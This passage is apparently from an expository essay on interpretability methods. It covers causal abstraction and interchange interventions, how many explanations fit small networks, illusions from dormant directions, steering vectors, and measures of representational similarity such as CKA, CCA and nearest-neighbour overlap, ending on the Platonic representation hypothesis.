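Neurons that carry "the state this city is in" will also match concepts that tend to go with the state, such as its climate or its time zone. We may not be able to tell which of these the model uses by recording activations, but we might be able to by changing them. If we overwrite the neurons with their values from a sentence about Dallas, and the model then gives "Austin" as the state capital, the neurons probably carry the state and not just the climate.

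Switching a component off is less informative because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the same effect can fit several accounts of what the component does. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to that region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so the disruption doesn't show what the silenced region itself does. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later components partly make up for the loss. Researchers can test an account better by predicting how the output should change as well as whether it will.

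### Swapping one variable

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the relation in the first pair (same or different) also holds in the second. If we code the objects as x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, each 0 or 1, a natural algorithm first checks whether x₁ = x₂ and whether x₃ = x₄, then answers "yes" if the two results agree.

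Another algorithm compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, then checks whether those results agree. The two algorithms give the same answer for all 16 inputs, because both output "yes" exactly when the number of ones is even. So we could never tell from a network's outputs which of the two it uses.

Here is a network for the task, simplified from one by Geiger and colleagues. It has four hidden neurons:

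h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Its output is |h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄|, and zero means "yes". Suppose we think h₁ and h₂ together carry "the first pair match". We can test this with an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's state from one run into another:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 1, 0, 0). The hidden activation is (0, 0, 0, 0) and the answer is "yes".
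2. Run it on a source input, (1, 0, 0, 1). The hidden activation is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the answer is again "yes".
3. Run the base input again, but give h₁ and h₂ their values from the source. The hidden activation becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), the output is 1 and the answer is "no".

The natural algorithm predicts this "no", since the first pair now counts as different while the second still matches. The rival doesn't, because x₁ differs from x₃ in both inputs, so copying h₁ and h₂ would change nothing if they encoded that comparison. No other neurons in the layer could encode it either, because the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both set all four hidden neurons to zero, but x₁ and x₃ match only in the first.

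The share of base and source pairs for which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's is the interchange intervention accuracy. The idea behind it is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some alignment map τ, which translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables, satisfies

τ(network after a change) = algorithm after the matching change

for every change in some chosen set. In practice, researchers mostly use changes that copy values from other inputs, as we did here.

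### Rotating before swapping

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neurons. Suppose two neurons hold a + b and a − b, where a and b are the algorithm's variables. A base input with a = 1 and b = 0 gives the activation (1, 1), and a source input with a = 0 and b = 1 gives (1, −1). Copying only a from the source to the base should give a = 0 and b = 0, which is the activation (0, 0). But copying the first neuron changes nothing, and copying the second gives (1, −1), which changes both variables.

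We can solve the problem by using the slanted axes (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The base then has coordinates (1.41, 0) and the source has coordinates (0, 1.41). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (0, 0), as we wanted.

Distributed alignment search finds such axes by training. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. The method rotates the activations, copies the chosen coordinates, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues report that on a harder version of the pairs task, researchers could not find the natural algorithm in any grouping of a trained network's neurons, but found it after a rotation.

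The search therefore selects an alignment map because it does well on the test. A high score shows that at least one map works, but not how many other maps and algorithms would also work.

### How many explanations pass?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, A and B, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. They asked four questions about whether explanations are unique, two for each of the usual ways of finding one. One way starts with a circuit and interprets its neurons as logic gates, while the other starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network.

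| Is it unique? | Test | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | gets every answer right on its own | 85 circuits |
| The interpretation of a circuit | gates fit the neurons' activations | 536 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | perfect interchange accuracy | both of the two they tried |
| The algorithm's location | perfect interchange accuracy | 159 mappings for the two algorithms |

The circuits have 45,543 interpretations in total, but many may differ only in cases that never arise. In another of the XOR networks, the output neuron receives two signals, p and q. In effect, p means that A and B are equal, and q means that they aren't both true. One interpretation reads the output neuron as "not p" and another as "q and not p". These disagree only if p and q are both false, which would require A and B to be different and both true. The test for interpretations uses ordinary inputs,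 so it can't separate the two. An interchange intervention could separate them by taking p from one input and q from another.

The results for algorithms are better evidence about interventions, and they are mixed. In the second network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain complexity, and four passed, in 12 different locations. Two of the four are the same algorithm with opposite labels, so a neuron labeled "both" in one is labeled "not both" in the other. This disagreement is harmless because a simple rule converts one label into its opposite. The remaining two add a step that doesn't change the result.

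In the main example, however, the two successful algorithms are really different. One checks that A or B is true and that they aren't both true. The other checks for A without B, or B without A. This network has only four inputs, which give 16 pairs of base and source, so each variable can be tested in only a few ways. A task with more inputs would allow more tests.

Larger networks also allow more alternative explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but adding gates beyond about four didn't reduce them further. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than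 one candidate. They could not enumerate every explanation for a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

### When the map does the work

All these searches limited the alignment map to groups of neurons or to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that:

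- someone could in principle list all the inputs, as with sentences;
- no layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network gives the right answer for every input.

In the proof, no layer loses information, so a map can split each activation into one number for the algorithm's variable and other numbers that identify the input. A swap combines the variable's number from one input with the remaining numbers from another, and usually no real input would produce that combination. We can therefore choose a map that turns the combination back into any activation, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. We can't do this with a rotation, because once we know where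 it sends a few activations, we know where it sends the rest.

Our network for the pairs task doesn't meet the second condition, which is why no map could find the rival algorithm in its hidden layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost always meet it.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such maps. They used a network that solved the pairs task, with four numbers per object, with more than 99% accuracy. For the natural algorithm, rotations worked well in the early layers but much worse in the third. A flexible nonlinear map was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the algorithm depended on the type of map. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights. For one algorithm, which begins by copying the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50% under every map. The theorem guarantees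 that a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, and they suspect that the maps they trained were too small to express it.

The results for language models are more striking. In the indirect object task, a model reads text such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the milk to" and should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, recording whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Using a complex map, they found a perfect match for it in untrained models of every size. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the first step onward.

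The theorem does not cover these untrained models, since they can't do the task. If swapping states through a map still makes them produce correct answers, the map must be supplying much of the computation. The same worry applies to powerful probes, and intervening on the network doesn't remove it.

Two further results suggest possible remedies. First, rotations became accurate only as the model learned the task, as we would expect of a good test. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but know of no principled reason to trust it. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task. Second, the learned map was inaccurate when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in its training.

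### Rocks and word processors

Philosophers encountered this problem before there were large networks to test. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton (a simple machine that moves through a series of states). Suppose a rock passes through the physical states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ while an automaton goes through A, B, A, B. If we let r₁ and r₃ stand for A, and r₂ and r₄ for B, the rock has gone through the automaton's steps. In 1992 John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules must match the program's structure.

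David Chalmers replied that, besides a matching history, a computer must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, and these parts must be ones that would also have responded correctly in situations that did not arise. We have no reason to think the rock would have gone through different states if the automaton had started from B. Interchange interventions test how a system responds in such situations, so causal abstraction looked like a good answer to Putnam and Searle.

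Geiger and colleagues recognise that Sutter's theorem revives the argument in a stronger form, because the maps it allows also satisfy Chalmers's conditions. They accept the result and hold that a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of maps. They see value in even the most permissive class, because the map specifies which internal changes would produce each output the algorithm predicts, which in principle gives complete control. But they deny that every true claim that a network implements an algorithm explains the network's behaviour.

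They give an example in which the two differ. A second circuit for the pairs task records whether the first pair match and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. No part of it compares the second pair. But if the first pair match and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too, so a map can compute the missing comparison from the two values the circuit stores. With that step built into the map, the circuit counts as an implementation of the natural algorithm. To change only "the first pair match", however, we also have to change the stored answer.

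### Which maps does generalisation justify?

Geiger and colleagues say the difference matters because we usually want to predict behaviour we haven't seen. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she uses the natural algorithm, she should succeed with arrows too, because she only needs to apply the same comparison to them. We have less reason to expect this of the second circuit, since it might have learned a separate answer for each combination of four familiar objects.

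This argument most directly supports requiring the map to succeed on kinds of input it wasn't trained on. That requirement rules out the maps that failed on new names, but it still allows nonlinear maps that generalise.

The case for linear maps is weaker. The reasons to prefer them are that later layers can easily read a variable that lies along a direction, and that a rotation is less likely than a nonlinear map to fit its training examples by accident. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables found with linear maps to predict how models would behave on variants of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency. But some small networks store sequences in a way that no rotation can separate. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, but their argument would give us no reason to reject a nonlinear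 map that kept working on new inputs. They expect the right restriction to vary between tasks and between kinds of system.

To judge generalisation, we also have to decide which new inputs belong to the task. Most people would say arrows do, but a network that fails on arrows may still implement the algorithm for faces. As with grue, the existing evidence doesn't determine how far the pattern should extend.

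### Dormant pathways

Even a single direction can pass an interchange test in a misleading way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that returns its input. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third neuron carries the signal to the output. The first also contains x, but it has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is dormant, meaning it is zero on every input.

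With 1 as the base and 3 as the source, suppose we copy only the component along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two neurons. The base activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The swap succeeds even though the neuron that carries the signal is unchanged, because copying along this direction activates the second neuron using the difference between the two inputs in the first.

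Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries the order of the names, first in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, then in the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average, which is what a successful swap should cause.

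| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Swapping the activation along one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, although swapping the whole layer did not change the model's output as intended. Most of the effect also disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output. Removing that part should have made no difference if the model normally used this direction to carry the signal. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. This problem can easily arise in MLP layers, because at least three quarters of the dimensions in this one have no effect on its output.

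In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. Méloux and colleagues report that the reply also argues, on pragmatic grounds, that the explanations still let people predict and control the model.

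The small network supports the first objection. We can rewrite its output as

2h₂ + h₃ = (h₁ + h₂) + (h₂ + h₃ − h₁)

On every input, the first bracket equals x and the second equals zero. Under this description, the "illusory" direction carries the signal and the rest of the network is dormant. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer exchanges the two roles, so the distinction in this example depends on treating the neuron axes as special. They reply that in GPT-2 the same rotation would have to mix activations from different components of the model. That gives us a reason, based on the architecture, to prefer one description of GPT-2. The swap alone doesn't give us one, because it succeeds under both descriptions.

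### Many vectors with one effect

To steer a model, researchers add a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to its activations and check whether the output changes as intended. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats two steering vectors as equivalent if they produce the same outputs for every input and every strength. Rescaling v is harmless, because changing α makes up for it. The more serious ambiguity comes from directions that later layers don't use. To a first approximation, adding any of these to v doesn't change the output.

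In the network with output 2h₂ + h₃, adding (0, 0, 1), (5, 0, 1) or (0, 1, −1) to the hidden activation always raises the output by 1. The first and last have the same effect even though they point in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.71. The approximation is exact here because the network is linear. In a real model, a direction that doesn't change the output for one input may change it for another, so testing many inputs should reduce the number of equivalent vectors.

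If adding a vector reliably makes a model more polite, that is good evidence that adding it again will have the same effect, but much weaker evidence that the model represents politeness along that direction.

### When are two interpretations the same?

If many interpretations fit one network, we might instead ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without identifying it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

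They first make variants of each model by changing only components that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model, measuring closeness by how well a linear map converts one set into the other. If the models share an interpretation, a model's activations should be closer to the other model's as often as to its own variants', and the score is 1. If each model's activations are always closer to those of its own variants, the score is 0.

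Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 implementations of each. Implementations of the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting ones, so the score also reflected how different the algorithms were. On the indirect object task, GPT-2 models averaged 0.13 with Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found a different circuit in each family. The test doesn't need a description of the algorithm, but making the variants requires knowing which components belong to the circuit.

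Equivalence in this sense also depends on which alignment maps we allow. If we allow only one map and the interpretation is the network's own full computation, only an exact copy of the network implements it. If we allow every map, then under the conditions of Sutter's theorem, every network that solves the task implements every algorithm for it. All interpretations are then equivalent, so equivalence no longer distinguishes between them.

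Some negative results don't depend on which class of mappings we choose. No mapping could recover a comparison of x₁ with x₃ from the hidden layer of our pairs network, because the layer no longer contains the information. Most negative results are weaker, since an algorithm that fails when we swap groups of neurons may succeed if we first rotate the layer's activations. A positive result shows that one mapping in the chosen class works on the inputs tested, but others in the class may work equally well. The result is more convincing if the mapping still works on new kinds of input and if the same search fails on an untrained copy of the network.

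## Do different networks learn the same concepts, and does the answer depend on the measure?

A feature for dogs found in only one network might be an accident of that network's training or of the method that found it. If dozens of separately trained networks had one, a better explanation might be that dogs form a real category that any good learner will find. Realists can use this argument against the view that every mapping depends on a chosen criterion. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) relate the argument to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

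Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. Other researchers joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection, and the hybrid still performed well.

The argument works only if networks converge, and whether they do depends on how we compare them. Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, and even when the numbers match, the twelfth neuron in one need not correspond to the twelfth in the other. Anyone comparing them therefore has to decide which differences to ignore.

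### Five measures

Suppose we show the same inputs to two networks and record the activations of one layer in each. We write these as tables X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and subtract each column's average from its entries.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and repeats this until no directions remain. A common score is the average squared correlation.

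Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether the two networks agree about which inputs are alike. It takes the dot product of every pair of rows in X, does the same for Y, and compares the results. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks and gave the formula

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

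Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also uses pairs of inputs. It calculates how dissimilar the two inputs in each pair are in each network, for example by distance, and correlates the two networks' lists of dissimilarities. Procrustes distance scales both tables to the same overall size, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and sums the remaining squared differences. It runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2. Nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k inputs closest to each input in each network and averages the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common.

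| Measure | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|
| CCA | any invertible linear map |
| Linear CKA and Procrustes distance | rotation, reflection, overall rescaling |
| RSA with distances | the same three, and any change that keeps the order of the distances if we correlate ranks |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | any change that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours |

### One layer, stretched two ways

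Suppose we show four photographs to a layer with two neurons. The first neuron's activation is positive if the photograph contains a dog, and the second's is positive if the scene is outdoors. We get representation Y by multiplying the first neuron's activations by 10, and representation Z by multiplying the second's by 10 instead.

| Photograph | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog outdoors | (½, ½) | (5, ½) | (½, 5) |
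| Dog indoors | (½, −½) | (5, −½) | (½, −5) |
| Empty field | (−½, ½) | (−5, ½) | (−½, 5) |
| Empty room | (−½, −½) | (−5, −½) | (−½, −5) |

The columns of X are orthonormal (each has length 1 and they are at right angles), so XᵀX is the identity matrix. YᵀX has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, and YᵀY has 100 and 1. The CKA of X and Y is 101/(1.41 × 100.005), or about 0.71. Every canonical correlation is 1, because stretching a neuron doesn't change its correlation with anything.

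| Measure | X and Y | Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| RSA, correlating distances | 0.50 | −0.49 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect fit) | 0.45 | 1.60 |
| Overlap of single nearest neighbours | tied | 0 |

A linear probe can read "dog" and "outdoors" perfectly from either Y or Z, so CCA is correct to score them as the same representation if we care about what a later layer could extract. But the nearest neighbour of the outdoor dog is the indoor dog in Y and the empty field in Z. Y and Z contain the same facts but weight them differently, as the pilot and the passenger do at Goodman's check-in desk, and the other measures are sensitive to this weighting.

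### Should a measure ignore every linear map?

Later weights can often cancel an invertible linear change to a layer, which is a good reason for a similarity measure to ignore such changes. Kornblith and colleagues reject this argument on three grounds.

There are three objections to similarity measures that are unaffected by invertible linear maps, such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA). First, if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, an invertible linear map can generally turn its activations into those of any other layer of the same width, so these measures give the same score whatever the network has learned. Second, gradient descent learns faster along directions in which the data vary a lot, so stretching a layer changes what the network learns next, even though it doesn't change the score. Rotating the layer has no such effect on learning if the starting weights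 are random and favour no direction. Third, the directions of greatest variation tend to be similar across networks, but CCA gives them no more weight than the directions that hardly vary.

One test of the measures used ten copies of a small image classifier, each trained from a different random start. The question was whether the layer most similar to a given layer in one copy would be the layer at the same depth in another. Linear CKA picked the layer at the same depth 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the forms of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. The result was less clear for transformers, where all the measures found some of the structure and one form of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth should match.

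*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a common step that shifts and rescales each neuron's output, is an invertible linear change that alters a network's behaviour. Rescaling preserves that behaviour only if the later weights change to match, and a measure that uses only one layer can't detect whether they have.

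### Do the measures track behaviour?

One reason to trust a measure would be that it responds to differences that affect what a network does and ignores the rest. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested this with BERT in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They deleted the directions of least variation from its last layer until, by each measure, the damaged layer was further from the original than the same layer in a BERT model trained from another random seed. With CKA, this took deleting 97% of the directions, by which point a probe's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews had dropped from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. With Procrustes distance it took about 85%, and with a weighted form of CCA about 55%.

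The stretched layer Y shows why CKA changes so late. Deleting its second neuron removes all the information about "outdoors", yet the CKA between the old and new versions is 0.99995. The weighted CCA, by contrast, was too sensitive. It placed the seventh layer of one BERT model further from the seventh layer of another with a different seed than from any other layer of its own network.

Ding and colleagues then calculated how well each measure's ranking of differences between networks matched the ranking of differences in their behaviour. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical.

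| What varied between the networks | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | film-review probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted directions | film-review probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed for the final stage of training | unusual test sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds for both stages of training | sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
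| Seeds for both stages of training | sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent, but all three measures did badly in the last two rows. In *ReSi*, a larger benchmark, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared 24 measures on six tests and found no overall winner. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. The order of two measures could reverse between tests even for the same model and data set. In a test of telling apart BERT models trained with different shares of random labels, CKA scored 0.59 and a form of nearest-neighbour overlap scored 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the models differed in how much they could rely on an artificial clue to the answer, CKA scored 0.38 and the neighbour measure 0.64.

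Similar performance also can't by itself establish that networks have converged. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that networks with very similar representations nearly always performed alike, but that networks often performed alike without having similar representations.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They name this hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, with the training data as the shadows on the wall.

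"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places by measuring how many of each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours two models had in common. Models that could solve more of a set of 19 tasks had more neighbours in common with one another. In a harder test, the paper gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then compared the neighbours. Better language models had more neighbours in common with the vision models, although many of the vision models had never been trained on text.

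The highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. This is well above the chance level of 10/1,023, or about 0.01, but most of the neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap between this score and a perfect 1 is noise or a major difference between the models.

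They suggest three causes of convergence. Each new task rules out some representations, larger models are more likely to find the best of those that remain, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also describe an idealised world in which the end point is exact. Some networks learn by predicting which observations occur close together, and the best solution gives two observations a and b the dot product

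log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding both within a short window. Suppose dogs and leads each appear in 1% of windows and appear together in 0.5%. The fraction is then 0.005/0.0001 = 50, and its logarithm is 3.9. If every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence, the frequencies would be the same in both, and so would the dot products, apart from the constant. Dot products determine a set of vectors up to rotation and reflection. Even in this ideal world, then, the shared representation would have definite distances but no definite neuron axes.

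Real pictures and sentences don't match so neatly. For example, Huh and colleagues mention the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. But they found that longer, more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models, as we would expect from the theory.

Their choice of measure matters to the argument. They tried CKA early on and saw only a very weak trend. They defend comparing nearest neighbours by arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important. That is a sensible way to compare networks, but they adopted it after CKA had given a weaker result. They also averaged each language model's activations over the whole caption, because the activation at the last word alone showed no strong signal.

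### Neighbours without distances

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Wide layers raise some scores automatically. For example, two tables of unrelated random numbers, each with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 neurons, have a linear CKA of about 0.8. Their nearest-neighbour overlap stays near 0.01 however many neurons there are. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck.

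Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the images. They repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers, for many such shuffles. The score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed is the threshold, and they rescale the observed score so that this threshold becomes zero. For example, an observed CKA of 0.84 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes (0.84 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.2.

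They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and calculated how strongly each score rose with the language model's ability.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since networks with the same distances would also have the same neighbours.

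*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers all the inputs and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two differences, the paper introduces a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores exact distances. For each network, it links the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. All 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. The score correlated at 0.97 with nearest-neighbour overlap.

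They then gave shared links less weight the more their lengths differed. Both the local and the global scores kept more than 80% of their value under a lenient rule, but less than 6% under a rule 100 times stricter. Any such rule must lower the scores, but the advantage of larger models also shrank, which is more informative. Networks seem to share the pattern of which inputs go together but to agree much less on distances.

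The correlation is weaker evidence that this pattern is global than it appears, because the two measures are bound to overlap. A shortest tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links.

### Comparing dictionaries across models

Two networks could agree on which inputs are close together without sharing any particular feature. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a more direct comparison of features. In 2024, Lan and colleagues matched SAE entries from different language models by how closely their activations correlated, and reported that the matched entries were also arranged similarly in the two models' spaces. The result supports shared features, but it covers only the entries that were matched, and many entries don't recur even between two SAEs trained on the same model.

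Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, use SAEs to explain why networks can agree on which inputs are neighbours but disagree on the distances between them. They suppose that every network encodes the same short list of attributes for an input, but that each network has its own directions and strengths for those attributes. For example, say a dog and a cat share the attributes "animal" and "pet", and a car has neither. If a network encodes both attributes with a strength of 1, the dot product of dog and cat is 2. If another network encodes "animal" with a strength of 3 and "pet" with a strength of 1, it is 10. The dot product of dog and car is zero in both networks, so the dog is closer to the cat than to the car in both.

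In support of this, they found that SAE codes from different models often agreed more than the original activations did. They measured agreement by checking whether the codes gave the same pairs of inputs similar representations, so the result is consistent with shared attributes but doesn't show which entry in one model's code corresponds to which entry in another's. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement scaled roughly with one over the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error does, which suggests that some of the differences between networks come from too little data.

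### Why would the world favour some concepts?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more general reason to expect agreement, the natural abstraction hypothesis. A gas contains an enormous number of particles, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarize almost everything about it that matters to someone across the room. He hypothesizes that most of the world can be summarized this way, that ordinary human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn to use them.

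In later work, he and David Lorell defined a "natural latent" by two conditions, which the bias of a coin can illustrate. If we split a long series of flips in half, neither half tells us anything more about the other once we know the bias, and we can estimate the bias well from either half alone. A dog's breed may come close to meeting both conditions for the front and back of the dog, since either end is often enough to identify the breed.

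The conditions matter because two learners that meet them must agree. Suppose that knowing a summary S makes two parts of a system independent, and that we can calculate another summary T from either part alone. Once we know S, one part can't help us predict anything about the other. But T calculated from one part perfectly predicts T calculated from the other, so S must already determine T. If two learners each have a summary that meets both conditions, each summary therefore determines the other, and they differ only in how they label the values, which means the concept is identifiable up to relabelling.

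The result is unusual because it does not depend on a similarity score, a dictionary size or a network architecture. It does depend on how we divide the system into parts, because a summary that is natural for the two ends of a dog may not be natural for its cells. The conditions also hold only approximately in practice, and some collections of parts have no natural latent at all. Agreement about neighbours does not test the hypothesis directly. A better test would be to look inside networks for features that meet the two conditions.

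### A shared world or a shared upbringing?

Networks might also learn similar representations because people build them in the same way. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared many networks trained on the same tasks and found that they clustered by architecture under both CKA and a form of CCA. The training objective also has an effect. Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained with captions had representations more similar to those of language models than other vision models did, and lost some of that similarity after further training to classify images.

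Architecture alone can't explain the similarity between trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on two different data sets had similar early layers, and that both were much less similar to untrained networks of the same design. Their later layers were less alike, as we might expect if networks learn the same basic visual patterns and then specialise.

The comparison between vision and language models is the best reply to the objection, because a model trained only on images and one trained only on text share no training data or objective. Most of the models tested were transformers, though, so they shared much of their architecture. People also chose what to photograph and what to write about. Both kinds of model could learn to associate dogs with leads because dog owners photograph their dogs and write about them. Comparing models trained on recordings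 that nobody selected, such as footage from unattended cameras, would help separate the effect of the world's structure from the effect of what people choose to record.

Landau and Keren (2026) write in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the existing evidence supports only the modest claim that models trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures. Huh and colleagues concede part of this, noting that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware, and that systems built for one narrow task may not converge with the rest.

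### Do networks that agree with one another agree with people?

Colour gives the clearest example of agreement with people. Huh and colleagues measured how often pairs of colours occur close together in photographs, and placed colours that often did so near each other. They also arranged 20 colour words by their distances in language models. Both layouts roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour differences, although nobody had trained the language models on colour vision.

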